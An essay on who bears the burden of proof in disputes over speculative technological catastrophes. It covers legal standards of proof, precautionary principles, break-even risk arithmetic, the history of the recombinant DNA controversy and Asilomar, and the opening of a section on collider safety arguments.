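# Who bears the burden of proof in disputes over speculative technological catastrophe

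## What a burden of proof is

The burden of proof is the duty to make the case on a disputed question, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence stays inconclusive. The term comes from law, but a similar question of who should carry the burden arises when one party (the proponent) wants to start a new activity and another (the objector) says it may cause a catastrophe. Biologists faced this question in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Physicists faced it over particle colliders, which a few critics feared might destroy the Earth. More recent disputes concern gain-of-function research, where virologists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities; solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight; mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules; and very capable AI.

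None of the feared catastrophes has happened, and nobody can safely run an experiment to test whether one could. So the outcome of these disputes depends heavily on who has to prove what, and to what standard.

### The terms in a criminal trial

In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden of proof. The defendant does not have to prove innocence, and jurors who still cannot tell whether the defendant is guilty after hearing all the evidence must acquit. The New York State Courts, in *What is burden of proof?*, use the definition from Black's Law Dictionary, under which the burden determines who loses if neither side has any evidence on a point or if the court cannot work out the answer. Courts need such a rule because, as the philosopher Lewis Ross (2024) points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, a judge cannot end a case with a "maybe".

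The default is what happens while the question is unresolved. For a defendant, it is acquittal. For a technology, it could be either going ahead with the activity or delaying it.

A lighter duty, the burden of production, requires a party to put forward enough specific evidence or argument that the other side has to answer. It can fall on a different party from the burden of proof, even over the same issue. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of American law on the subject, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must first produce evidence of having acted in self-defence but doesn't have to prove it, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

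The standard of proof, which sets how strong the case must be, is a separate matter. Criminal courts in many countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only proof on the balance of probabilities, which usually means "more likely than not". This difference can affect the outcome, and Ross notes that some people acquitted of sexual assault in a criminal court later lose in a civil court over the same conduct.

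One way to set the standard of proof is to compare how bad each kind of mistake would be. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Let q be the probability of guilt. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, convicting has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − q) and acquitting has an expected harm of q. These are equal when q is 10/11, so a court should convict only when it is at least about 90 per cent confident. Larry Laudan, a philosopher who thought that courts underrate the harm done by guilty people who go free, at one point suggested about 65 per cent, which implies that a wrongful conviction is less than twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Ross resists this reasoning, partly because in a dangerous enough society it would justify imprisoning people on mere suspicion.

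A decision about a potentially dangerous technology can go wrong by stopping something safe or by allowing something catastrophic. One mistake can do millions of times more harm than the other, which makes it hard to apply standards of proof that people developed for theft and broken contracts.

### Believing a danger and acting on it

In science, whoever claims that an effect exists has the burden of showing it, and until they do, other scientists proceed as if it did not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of error. A type I error, or false positive, is concluding that there is an effect when there is none, and a type II error, or false negative, is missing a real effect. Scientists guard mainly against false positives, because a false claim that gets into the textbooks can mislead later work for years.

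That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but often a bad one for deciding what to do. Suppose mechanics are unsure whether an aircraft engine has a serious defect. Nobody would insist on proof to the standard of a physics journal before grounding the plane, because delaying a flight with a sound engine is a much smaller mistake than taking off with a bad one. Similarly, if the first toxicology studies of a new chemical are suggestive but inconclusive, they may justify keeping it out of drinking water even though they don't justify a textbook statement that it is poisonous.

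The burden of proof for believing a claim is different from the burden for acting on it, so a person can consistently hold that a danger is unproven and that someone should take precautions against it. People on both sides of a dispute confuse the two. A proponent who says "there is no evidence of harm" has perhaps answered the question about belief, but hasn't settled whether the activity should go ahead. An objector who wins a precaution has not shown that the danger is real. Toxicologists are fairly good at keeping the two burdens separate. They commonly divide a dose that seemed acceptable in animals by 100 to set a limit for people, and they treat the 100 as a safety margin, not as a claim that humans are a hundred times more sensitive.

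### What the default does when evidence is thin

At a 2014 symposium on gain-of-function research, Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said she expected many experiments to fall into a "grey zone", where informed people disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). The burden of proof determines whether these experiments go ahead, even when the evidence is the same. All of them stop if researchers must prove that an experiment is needed, whereas all of them proceed if research is allowed until the government shows that it is unacceptable.

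Suppose reviewers sort a hundred proposals and find ten plainly acceptable, ten plainly unacceptable and eighty in dispute. Changing the default would reverse the decision on all eighty. Better evidence might shrink the disputed group to five, and the default would then matter little. When the feared catastrophe has never happened, nearly every case is in dispute, which explains why Harvey Fineberg, who opened the same symposium, thought it worth tracing how the burden had moved.

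Charo added that whoever carries the burden has the harder task. This affects what people investigate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* presents the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri's argument that a company that has to show its product is safe has a reason to study it, while a company whose product counts as safe until proven otherwise may prefer not to study it. In a loose parallel from criminal law, one reason Ross considers for protecting defendants is that the prosecution nearly always has more money, staff and power. In disputes over technology, the proponent usually has the laboratory, the data and the budget, so the same reasoning tends to favour putting at least part of the burden on the proponent.

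### Rio, Wingspread and five possible rules

The best-known attempts to write a default into policy are versions of the precautionary principle, which allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has scientifically established it. People often mistakenly quote two of these versions as if they were interchangeable.

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out one argument for delay, but it does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. A government could follow the principle fully and still expect opponents of a technology to make the case for restricting it, as long as it did not demand certainty.

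The Wingspread statement goes further than the Rio wording. It came out of a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at the Wingspread conference centre in January 1998, organised by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation that links science with the public interest. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains the statement, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public". Unlike Rio, the statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment and doesn't require measures to be cost-effective, though it does call for an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

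The Wingspread statement doesn't specify a standard of proof. SEHN's announcement says proponents must "vouch for its harmlessness", which sounds close to a demand for certainty, and critics have objected that such a demand would halt all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that reading a misconception, because proponents need only show safety "to a certain threshold". That may be right, but the statement doesn't give a threshold, and much of the quarrel between critics and defenders is about what it should be.

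Burdens, standards and defaults combine in many ways. Five combinations cover most of what people have proposed for dangerous technologies:

- The objector-proves-danger rule lets the activity go ahead unless the objector shows that it is dangerous. Charo's researchers who are free to proceed until an authority stops them are working under it.
- Under the proponent-proves-safety rule the activity waits until its proponent shows that it is acceptably safe. Drug licensing is a familiar case, and Wingspread would extend the idea to every activity that threatens health or the environment.
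- The two-step rule starts with the objector, who must describe a specific and coherent way for harm to occur. The proponent must then answer it. This resembles the treatment of self-defence in court, and Arcuri has proposed a similar sharing of the burden between regulators and proponents.
- A graduated rule matches precautions to the estimated hazard of each class of activity, and regulators revise them as test results arrive. The economist Alan Randall's version of the precautionary principle has this shape: evidence stronger than E of a threat worse than T calls for a remedy more potent than R. Randall also wants the remedies themselves to produce new evidence about the threat.
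- The expected-cost rule gives neither side a presumption in its favour. The decision follows from probabilities multiplied by gains and losses.

### The break-even probability

The expected-cost rule is the only one of the five with arithmetic built in, and the arithmetic is useful even to people who reject the rule. Suppose an activity brings a benefit B, and with probability p it causes a catastrophe with a loss L. The expected gain is B − pL, so going ahead makes sense only while pL is smaller than B. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

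p* = B / L

(If the catastrophe would wipe out the benefit as well, the exact figure is B / (B + L). When L is vastly larger than B the difference is negligible.)

If an activity worth $10 billion might kill everyone alive, the potential loss is eight billion lives. At $5 million each, that comes to $40,000 trillion. Dividing the benefit by this loss gives a break-even probability, p*, of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in four million. If the probability of catastrophe is higher than that, the expected loss exceeds the benefit. A larger benefit raises p*, so a technology worth $10 trillion would break even at one in 4,000. Counting future generations in the loss lowers p*.

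The formula resembles the Hand rule in negligence law. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Here the precaution is to forgo the activity, and its cost is the lost benefit. Sunstein (2024), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends a similar tool, "breakeven analysis", to agencies that cannot quantify a regulation's benefits. They ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the regulation's cost.

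Direct testing can't realistically show that the risk of a catastrophe is below one in four million. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below p, an experimenter needs roughly 3/p trials in a row without a failure, which in this example means 12 million trials. Manufacturers can do something like that with a cheap switch, but each trial of an activity that might kill everyone carries the risk being tested, and the first failure would kill the experimenters and end the testing.

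Engineers often get very small probabilities by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards, but this works only if the safeguards fail independently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three safety valves each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, so the chance that all three fail together seems to be one in a billion. But the valves are in the same factory hall, and one fire can destroy them all. Claims about untestable catastrophes rest on similar arguments, drawn from theory or from the natural record, and the chance that such an argument contains a mistake may be far higher than the chance of the disaster it rules out. If the arguments don't convince, the dispute can be settled only by a presumption.

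Even the best available numbers may not settle a dispute, because modest changes to them can reverse the result. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, estimated the costs and benefits of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in a 2004 book on catastrophic risks. Some feared the collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth's matter into more of its own kind. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reworks the sums. Leaving the catastrophe aside, Posner's figures make the collider worth $400 million more than it costs. He puts the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion and the yearly chance at one in 10 million. Over ten years of operation, with later years discounted, that is an expected loss of $500 million, so the collider should not run. With a probability of one in 500 million, an upper bound from a team at the European laboratory CERN, the expected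 loss drops to $10 million and the collider should run. But if the yearly scientific benefit is $200 million instead of $250 million, the collider costs more than it is worth even without the risk of strangelets.

The $600 trillion figure values a life at $50,000, because Posner cuts the value of a life a hundredfold when the risk of death is very small. Parson finds Posner's reasons for this unpersuasive. He concludes that when figures are this easy to adjust, people mostly produce them to justify decisions they have already made on other grounds.

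That seems right about colliders. Working out p* establishes how safe is safe enough, which is a standard of proof, but it doesn't determine who has to meet that standard. If one expert puts the risk at one in a million and another at one in a billion, and p* lies between them, the case is back in Charo's grey zone.

### Against one-sided burdens

Some people would rather have no presumption. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics and suffering, argues in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* that any strongly lopsided burden leads to extreme conclusions. For example, regulators might have one preliminary study on each of two new pesticides. Pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, and pesticide B shows no sign of it. If regulators must assume the worst until someone proves otherwise, they have to put as much effort into restricting B as A. Tomasik would have them estimate the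 chance of harm instead, say 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, and treat the two accordingly.

A second example concerns paper mills. Chlorine bleaching produces dioxin, a potent carcinogen. Suppose a chemist finds an equally cheap bleach with different by-products that nobody has studied. These are probably less harmful than dioxin, since few things are as harmful. A rule that assumes the worst about the new bleach keeps the mills on chlorine, or at least gives them no reason to switch.

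The pesticide example works only against a crude rule, as Tomasik more or less admits. If the proponent must prove safety to a reasonable threshold, B is already closer to approval than A, and regulators can treat them differently. The bleach example is harder to answer, because any rule that makes new things wait also protects whatever is already in use, including things everyone knows are harmful. Delay also harms people, and putting the burden on the proponent tends to hide that harm. Tomasik makes the same complaint about the opposite presumption, since assuming no harm can be as short-sighted as assuming great harm.

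Tomasik drops the presumption of danger but is still cautious about radical technologies. If molecular nanotechnology works, people can enjoy it for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades matters little by comparison, whereas a disaster might be permanent. On expected-value grounds, Tomasik therefore favors going slowly, but not so slowly that less scrupulous developers get there first. In such cases, someone who calculates expected values and someone who presumes danger may well recommend the same thing.

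### Unlimited losses and the price of precaution

In the break-even formula, p* shrinks as L grows, and it goes to zero if L has no upper limit. Some people think human extinction is an unlimited loss because it would also prevent every later generation. If so, no finite benefit could justify an activity with even the slightest chance of causing it. But refusing the activity might also carry a slight chance of extinction, perhaps because a government banned research that would have stopped a plague. The expected loss is then unlimited either way, so the formula can't be used to decide whether to allow the activity.

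In *The Black Hole Challenge*, the philosopher Christian Munthe (2019) describes a related problem. When the possible harm is ultimate, there is always a reason to investigate a little longer before deciding, and that reason is always at least as strong as the reasons for doing something else. Every such risk could therefore consume all the time and money available, like a black hole. Munthe compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of eternal damnation is enough to make religious observance prudent. On this view, people who urge action on tiny risks of extinction should explain why the same reasoning doesn't lead them to practice a religion.

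An obvious reply is to ignore threats with too little evidence behind them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, has answered Munthe this way, arguing that the scenarios for extinction have better support than the scenarios for hell. Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, similarly defends strong precaution against open-ended losses and rejects the usual default in favour of new technology, but only where science indicates a real possibility of disaster, as opposed to a merely logical one. Munthe objects that any such cut-off is arbitrary, and that choosing one just raises the original question of how much to spend on checking uncertain threats. This objection is philosophically fair, but a cut-off is still of some use in practice because it rules out threats for which nobody can describe a mechanism. It helps less with threats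 like the strangelet, for which physicists could describe the mechanism quite well but thought it all but impossible.

Read's position also depends on the upside being relatively small. Read argues that nobody needs a detailed model of greenhouse gases to see that a modest gain is not worth an open-ended loss. The argument would have to change for a technology with a very large upside.

Munthe's answer is to limit what he calls the price of precaution: the direct cost of studying a risk, any new risks that the study creates, and the benefits that people lose while they wait. A limit is needed even if society chooses the cheapest precaution that meets its safety target, as the philosopher Daniel Steel recommends, because an extreme target can still require society to give up everything. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2014) add in *Averting Catastrophes* that society faces several possible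 catastrophes at once, and measures that would each be worth their cost in isolation may not all be worth taking together.

Munthe considers two ways to set the limit. One is to look for an option that is "good enough". The options range from using a technology today to never using it, with longer and longer studies in between. If a medium-length study would give a good enough basis for deciding, then acting sooner is irresponsible, and each year of study beyond that is much harder to justify. How much delay is acceptable depends on the alternatives. A new drug for a disease that already has a decent treatment can wait longer than a drug for a disease with none. But nobody has worked out what makes an option good enough when extinction is at stake.

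The other way is practical, and Munthe finds it slightly more promising. Decision-makers set in advance when the investigation will end and under what conditions they will abandon it sooner. Fixed end-points help because people are reluctant to start an open-ended project and, once they have started, reluctant to stop. Munthe accepts that the exact points will be somewhat arbitrary. When one arrives, the decision-makers are supposed to decide based on what they have learned. If that is inconclusive, they will still need a default.

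## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to the 1980s

Recombinant DNA became possible in the early 1970s, when biologists learned to cut DNA with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that can leave "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut with the same enzyme will join, even if they come from different organisms. Biologists could then splice a foreign gene into a vector (a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA) and put the vector into a host cell. Each time the host divided, it copied the foreign gene along with its own. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used the K-12 strain, which came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s.

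Nobody knew whether hybrids made with recombinant DNA could be dangerous, and the experiments that might have answered the question were the ones people were worried about. So biologists had to choose a default with almost no data.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The dispute began over an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing in 1971. He intended to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, and put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991) describes the call and its consequences. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, in 1975 and spent much of the next few years on the controversy.

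The National Academies' *Genetic Engineering of Plants* explains that the fear seemed far-fetched but was hard to dismiss. SV40 was not known to cause cancer in people, but it caused cancer in mice and hamsters and made human cells in culture grow abnormally. If a laboratory worker swallowed the bacteria, they might carry the viral genes into the gut and settle there. Pollack couldn't show that this would happen, but he had described a specific route to harm, which is roughly what it takes to meet a burden of production, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment.

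Some of the evidence was reassuring. Early polio vaccine had contained SV40 by accident, so millions of people had already received the virus. In January 1973 about 100 scientists reviewed the data at a conference Berg helped organise. They found no sign that cancer had become more common among the recipients, although they wanted a fuller survey. At the same meeting Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the people who died could easily have no connection to the work.

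### The Berg letter

That summer Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a research conference about an enzyme that made splicing much easier. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. His committee responded in July 1974 with the Berg letter, which asked scientists worldwide to hold off voluntarily from two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee wanted researchers to "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA but did not ask them to stop. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

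For the two listed kinds of experiment, the letter changed the default from going ahead to waiting, although nobody had shown that the experiments were dangerous. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition turned out to matter more, because under it scientists could resume without proving that the new organisms were harmless.

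The letter had no legal force, but everyone observed the pause, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). (Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, had co-written the 1973 request to the Academy.) Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped some of his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who studied gut infections in London, wished that the committee had put its case "less pompously".

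### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, nearly all of them molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen. Also there were 16 journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they couldn't reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

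On the second day a panel proposed an elaborate system of hazard classes and safeguards. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now called for ending the pause without such restrictions. Singer asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone believed that the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". Both questions put the burden of proof on Watson's side. Singer assumed that the pause should continue unless new evidence justified ending it, and Brenner set a standard of proof that nobody could meet. Watson might have answered that the pause had been imposed without meeting any standard of proof.

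Brenner also promoted biological containment, the idea that did most to break the deadlock. It meant using bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. Some of the virus specialists designed a safer vector on paper overnight. A separate panel on animal viruses had at first recommended going ahead under existing rules for tumour viruses. Only Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, dissented and wanted to wait for safer vectors. A day later the panel unanimously endorsed using both physical and biological containment when putting viral DNA into bacteria.

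On the last morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should proceed "with appropriate safeguards". Four or five people, including Watson, voted against the organisers' full statement. Stanley Cohen, Boyer's collaborator, protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The next day NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the final version that June as *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975).

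### How the 1976 guidelines worked

NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976. They applied only to research that NIH paid for, and the penalty for breaking them was loss of funding. In September, NIH published an environmental impact statement, *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), which sets out the guidelines and the reasons for them.

The first part was physical containment, in four levels:

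| Level | Estimated risk | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Minimal | Ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard hygiene |
| P2 | Low | Limited access during experiments; safety cabinets for work that makes a lot of airborne droplets |
| P3 | Moderate | Separation from public areas; air flowing inwards; safety cabinets for all work with open vessels |
| P4 | High | Isolated, sealed facility with airlocks, showers and treated air and waste; work through gloves in gas-tight cabinets |

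The second part was biological containment, which had three levels for *E. coli* K-12. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain with approved vectors. EK2 meant a strain or vector that had been deliberately weakened genetically. Laboratory tests had to show that no more than one in 100 million cells would preserve the foreign DNA under natural conditions. EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed independent tests of its weakness in animals and other relevant settings.

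Researchers then matched each experiment to a combination of levels. They had to consider ten factors, including whether the source organism carried toxin genes, how pure the DNA was, how well the host and vector could survive outside the laboratory, and how closely the source was related to humans. Relatedness mattered because DNA from a close relative seemed more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. "Shotgun" experiments, which put unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA into bacteria, required P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2 if the DNA came from primates, so a more secure laboratory could make up for a less thoroughly tested strain. For DNA from other mammals, P3 with EK2 was enough. NIH banned some experiments, including any that used DNA from organisms it considered more than a low risk, and any deliberate release into the environment.

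This was a graduated rule. NIH also considered requiring a P4 laboratory for every experiment, but so few of these laboratories existed that the requirement would have amounted to a ban on much of the research.

The burden fell mostly on the researcher, who had to estimate the hazard, choose the containment levels and provide the safeguards. A university committee checked this, and NIH's reviewers checked it again. For moderate- and high-risk experiments, the RAC also had to certify the bacterial strain before work could begin. But researchers only had to show that the new organisms would probably stay contained, not that they were harmless, which nobody could have proved in 1976. Objectors didn't have to prove anything about the listed hazards, because the guidelines already assumed them. NIH called these hazards "purely speculative" and knew of no case in which recombinant DNA had created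 a dangerous organism.

NIH argued that most hybrids would die out anyway, because foreign genes are usually a handicap to a bacterium. If a new strain made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival, it would fall to one cell in a million in roughly 200 generations, or a little over a week for fast-growing bacteria. The argument fails for genes that help the bacterium, such as those for antibiotic resistance. NIH also acknowledged that, with so little data, its confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on scientists' judgement.

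The NIH rules were stricter than Asilomar's. Under the conference's wording, for example, a researcher could put a piece of SV40 that did not cause cancer into *E. coli* with minimal containment, but NIH required level P3 or P4.

Containment works better against some dangers than others. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, supposes that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would then halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay an outbreak that destroys civilisation by only about a month. Grace also reports that the weakened strains of *E. coli* were hardier than people believed at the time. If the worst fears about recombinant DNA had been correct, the guidelines might not have been nearly enough.

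### The evidence from Falmouth and from mice

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review existing experiments on K-12. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it generally passed through the gut within days without settling there. Researchers had also tried and failed to turn it into a pathogen by adding genes from bacteria that do cause disease. Disease-causing strains depend on many genes working together, so it seemed very unlikely that a random piece of foreign DNA would supply what was missing. The participants concluded that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. Curtiss, whose 1974 memorandum had asked for tighter rules, had reached much the same view a few months earlier.

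A few participants complained afterwards that the official summary went too far. They accepted that K-12 itself was unlikely to cause an epidemic, but thought it might still pass its new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut. Anderson and a British colleague, William Smith, had presented evidence at Asilomar that this risk was low, which was a weaker claim than the one about epidemics.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, tested the original fear more directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents and infects mice so easily that even a small dose leaves antibodies in their blood. This made it well suited to testing whether viral genes could escape from gut bacteria and start an infection. Working in a P4 laboratory, their team put the complete polyoma genome into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The live bacteria caused no polyoma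 infections. Some other preparations did when injected, including purified DNA and bacterial viruses that carried two copies of the polyoma genome joined end to end, but they were far less infectious than polyoma itself.

The experiment tested only one virus and one species of bacterium, so it could not show that all recombinant DNA was safe. But the team had chosen conditions that favoured infection, so the negative result is more informative than one from an arbitrary virus.

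Fredrickson recounts in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that opponents sued in May 1977 to block the mouse study. A federal court refused an injunction in March 1978, finding that NIH had taken a "hard look" at the consequences. Rowe, Martin and their colleagues published the results in March 1979, two months after NIH first relaxed the guidelines. The first relaxation therefore rested mainly on Falmouth and on experience with K-12, and the mouse results supported the later ones.

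### Thirty months to revise the rules

NIH had promised in 1976 to revise the guidelines often. It had chosen guidelines over legally binding regulations partly because they were easier to change, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains. But it set no procedure for changing them and gave officials no discretion to make small adjustments. Fredrickson thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

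The RAC began a new draft of the guidelines in January 1977 and delivered it in September. NIH held a two-day hearing in December and consulted further experts on viruses and plant diseases. The draft went to Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose staff asked how it fitted every relevant law. The government published it for comment in July 1978, held another hearing in September and reviewed 170 letters. The new guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. Meanwhile, members of Congress had introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, and the environmental group Friends of the Earth had sued to stop all of it.

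LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of an agreed procedure for changing the first rules did more damage than their strictness. Without one, any proposed change could look like a violation. People who wanted to relax a rule had to meet the burden of proof before one audience after another, and nobody had told them how much evidence would be enough. By early 1979 even Singer was complaining that the RAC had started to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

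Britain avoided some of this. Its authorities set minimum rules and let them develop case by case, while the Americans wrote a long code.

Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set back recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. He is a former member of the committee, so he is not a neutral judge. But his estimate is plausible because the voluntary pause lasted about seven months, many experiments continued under the guidelines, and the rules loosened quickly in the early 1980s. Medicine may have been delayed even less, since Berg and Singer say useful products took longer than scientists had predicted because the experiments were harder than they looked.

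### Who carried the burden after 1978

The revised guidelines exempted many experiments that NIH now judged harmless and lowered the containment requirements for others. They also added a procedure for further changes. The NIH director could exempt more classes of experiment after public notice and comment and a finding that they posed no significant risk to health or the environment.

The *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, titled its 1978 item on the relaxation *Shifting the Burden of Proof*. Fredrickson's history of the revision doesn't describe it that way, and the headline seems only partly right. Researchers could now go ahead with exempt experiments by default, and anyone who wanted the restrictions back would have to argue for them. For everything else, the burden stayed with whoever wanted a rule relaxed. The important change there was an explicit standard of proof, "no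 significant risk", which is much easier to meet than Brenner's "absolutely no hazard".

NIH used the procedure to hand most of the remaining oversight to local institutions by about 1982. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to go further by abolishing the RAC and making the guidelines voluntary, but Fredrickson and Ray Thornton, the committee's new chairman, kept both in place while continuing to relax the rules.

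### Scientists as judges in their own case

Some people objected to the process from the beginning. At Asilomar the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter saying that molecular biologists were not "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". The letter, written partly by molecular biologists, called for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss it. A panel of lawyers had a bigger effect when they warned the scientists about liability and outside regulation. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

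The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the Harvard biologist George Wald complained that some pioneers of the research sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it. Privately funded work did not have to follow the guidelines, although the Congressional Research Service (1982) found that most companies complied voluntarily.

NIH responded by holding public hearings, and in 1978 Califano added non-scientists to the RAC. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested because they feared that lay members would not understand the issues. In *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, Russell (1984) looked at 32 countries and found that scientists on the whole kept the dominant voice.

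The best test of Berg's fear took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition. The universities agreed to suspend P3 work while a board of eight citizens, none of them experts in recombinant DNA, studied the question. The board spent several months hearing from scientists on both sides. It concluded that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. This standard puts the burden of proof on the proponent and lets the public judge whether the proponent has met it.

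The board still recommended allowing the research. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and permitted it under rules that Time's *Doomsday* describes as only slightly stricter than NIH's. So a lay group with no stake in the experiments reached almost the same conclusion as the scientists. This is some evidence that self-interest had not badly distorted the guidelines, though the board relied on scientists for its information and this was only one city.

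### Misuse and ethics

Asilomar's organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, complained that the organisers concentrated on experiments scientists wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse. Berg and Singer replied that the conference had too little time and that it was premature to discuss such speculative applications.

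The second reason is awkward, because the accidents discussed were speculative too. The better defence is that they were more urgent, because laboratories were ready to do the experiments, whereas nobody was close to altering human embryos. Weapons did get some attention, as one of the conference's working groups recommended a treaty to ban military uses. In July 1975 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told Baltimore that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered them. Still, leaving a danger off the agenda has the same effect as requiring objectors to prove it, since research goes ahead until someone raises the matter elsewhere and wins.

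### Whether the hazards were overstated

Twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done "literally millions" of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. They concluded that the people who had seen no special danger were right. Grace adds that someone who recommends precautions may still think disaster unlikely, so a safe outcome doesn't prove the precautions foolish. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

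Walters thinks not, because in 1973 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm. That is probably right about the Berg letter, but less clear about the rules that followed. Anderson and Smith presented their results on K-12 in 1975, and one of Asilomar's own working groups had calculated how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to take this in. Fredrickson later regretted that the people who wrote the guidelines had not consulted more experts on infection, who had a better sense of how improbable an epidemic was. Thornton likewise suspected that the lack of such advice had made the first restrictions too severe. If a meeting like the one at Falmouth had been held in 1975, the rules might have been looser from the start.

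## Collider black holes: the physicists' safety argument

Biologists could test a small version of the accident they feared by feeding altered bacteria to mice. Physicists can't run a similar test for particle colliders, which smash subatomic particles together at nearly the speed of light, because the feared accident would destroy the Earth. They have had to argue from theory and from what has already happened in nature.

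### Three in a million

Physicists first took such a possibility seriously in the 1940s at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, when they asked whether a nuclear explosion could start an unstoppable fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), describes the analysis by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller. They found it unreasonable to expect nitrogen nuclei in the air to keep fusing, and thought it even less likely that a reaction would consume the whole atmosphere. But they gave no probability, admitted that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work because they had too little experimental data.

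In an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the theory, about this. Bethe thought that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

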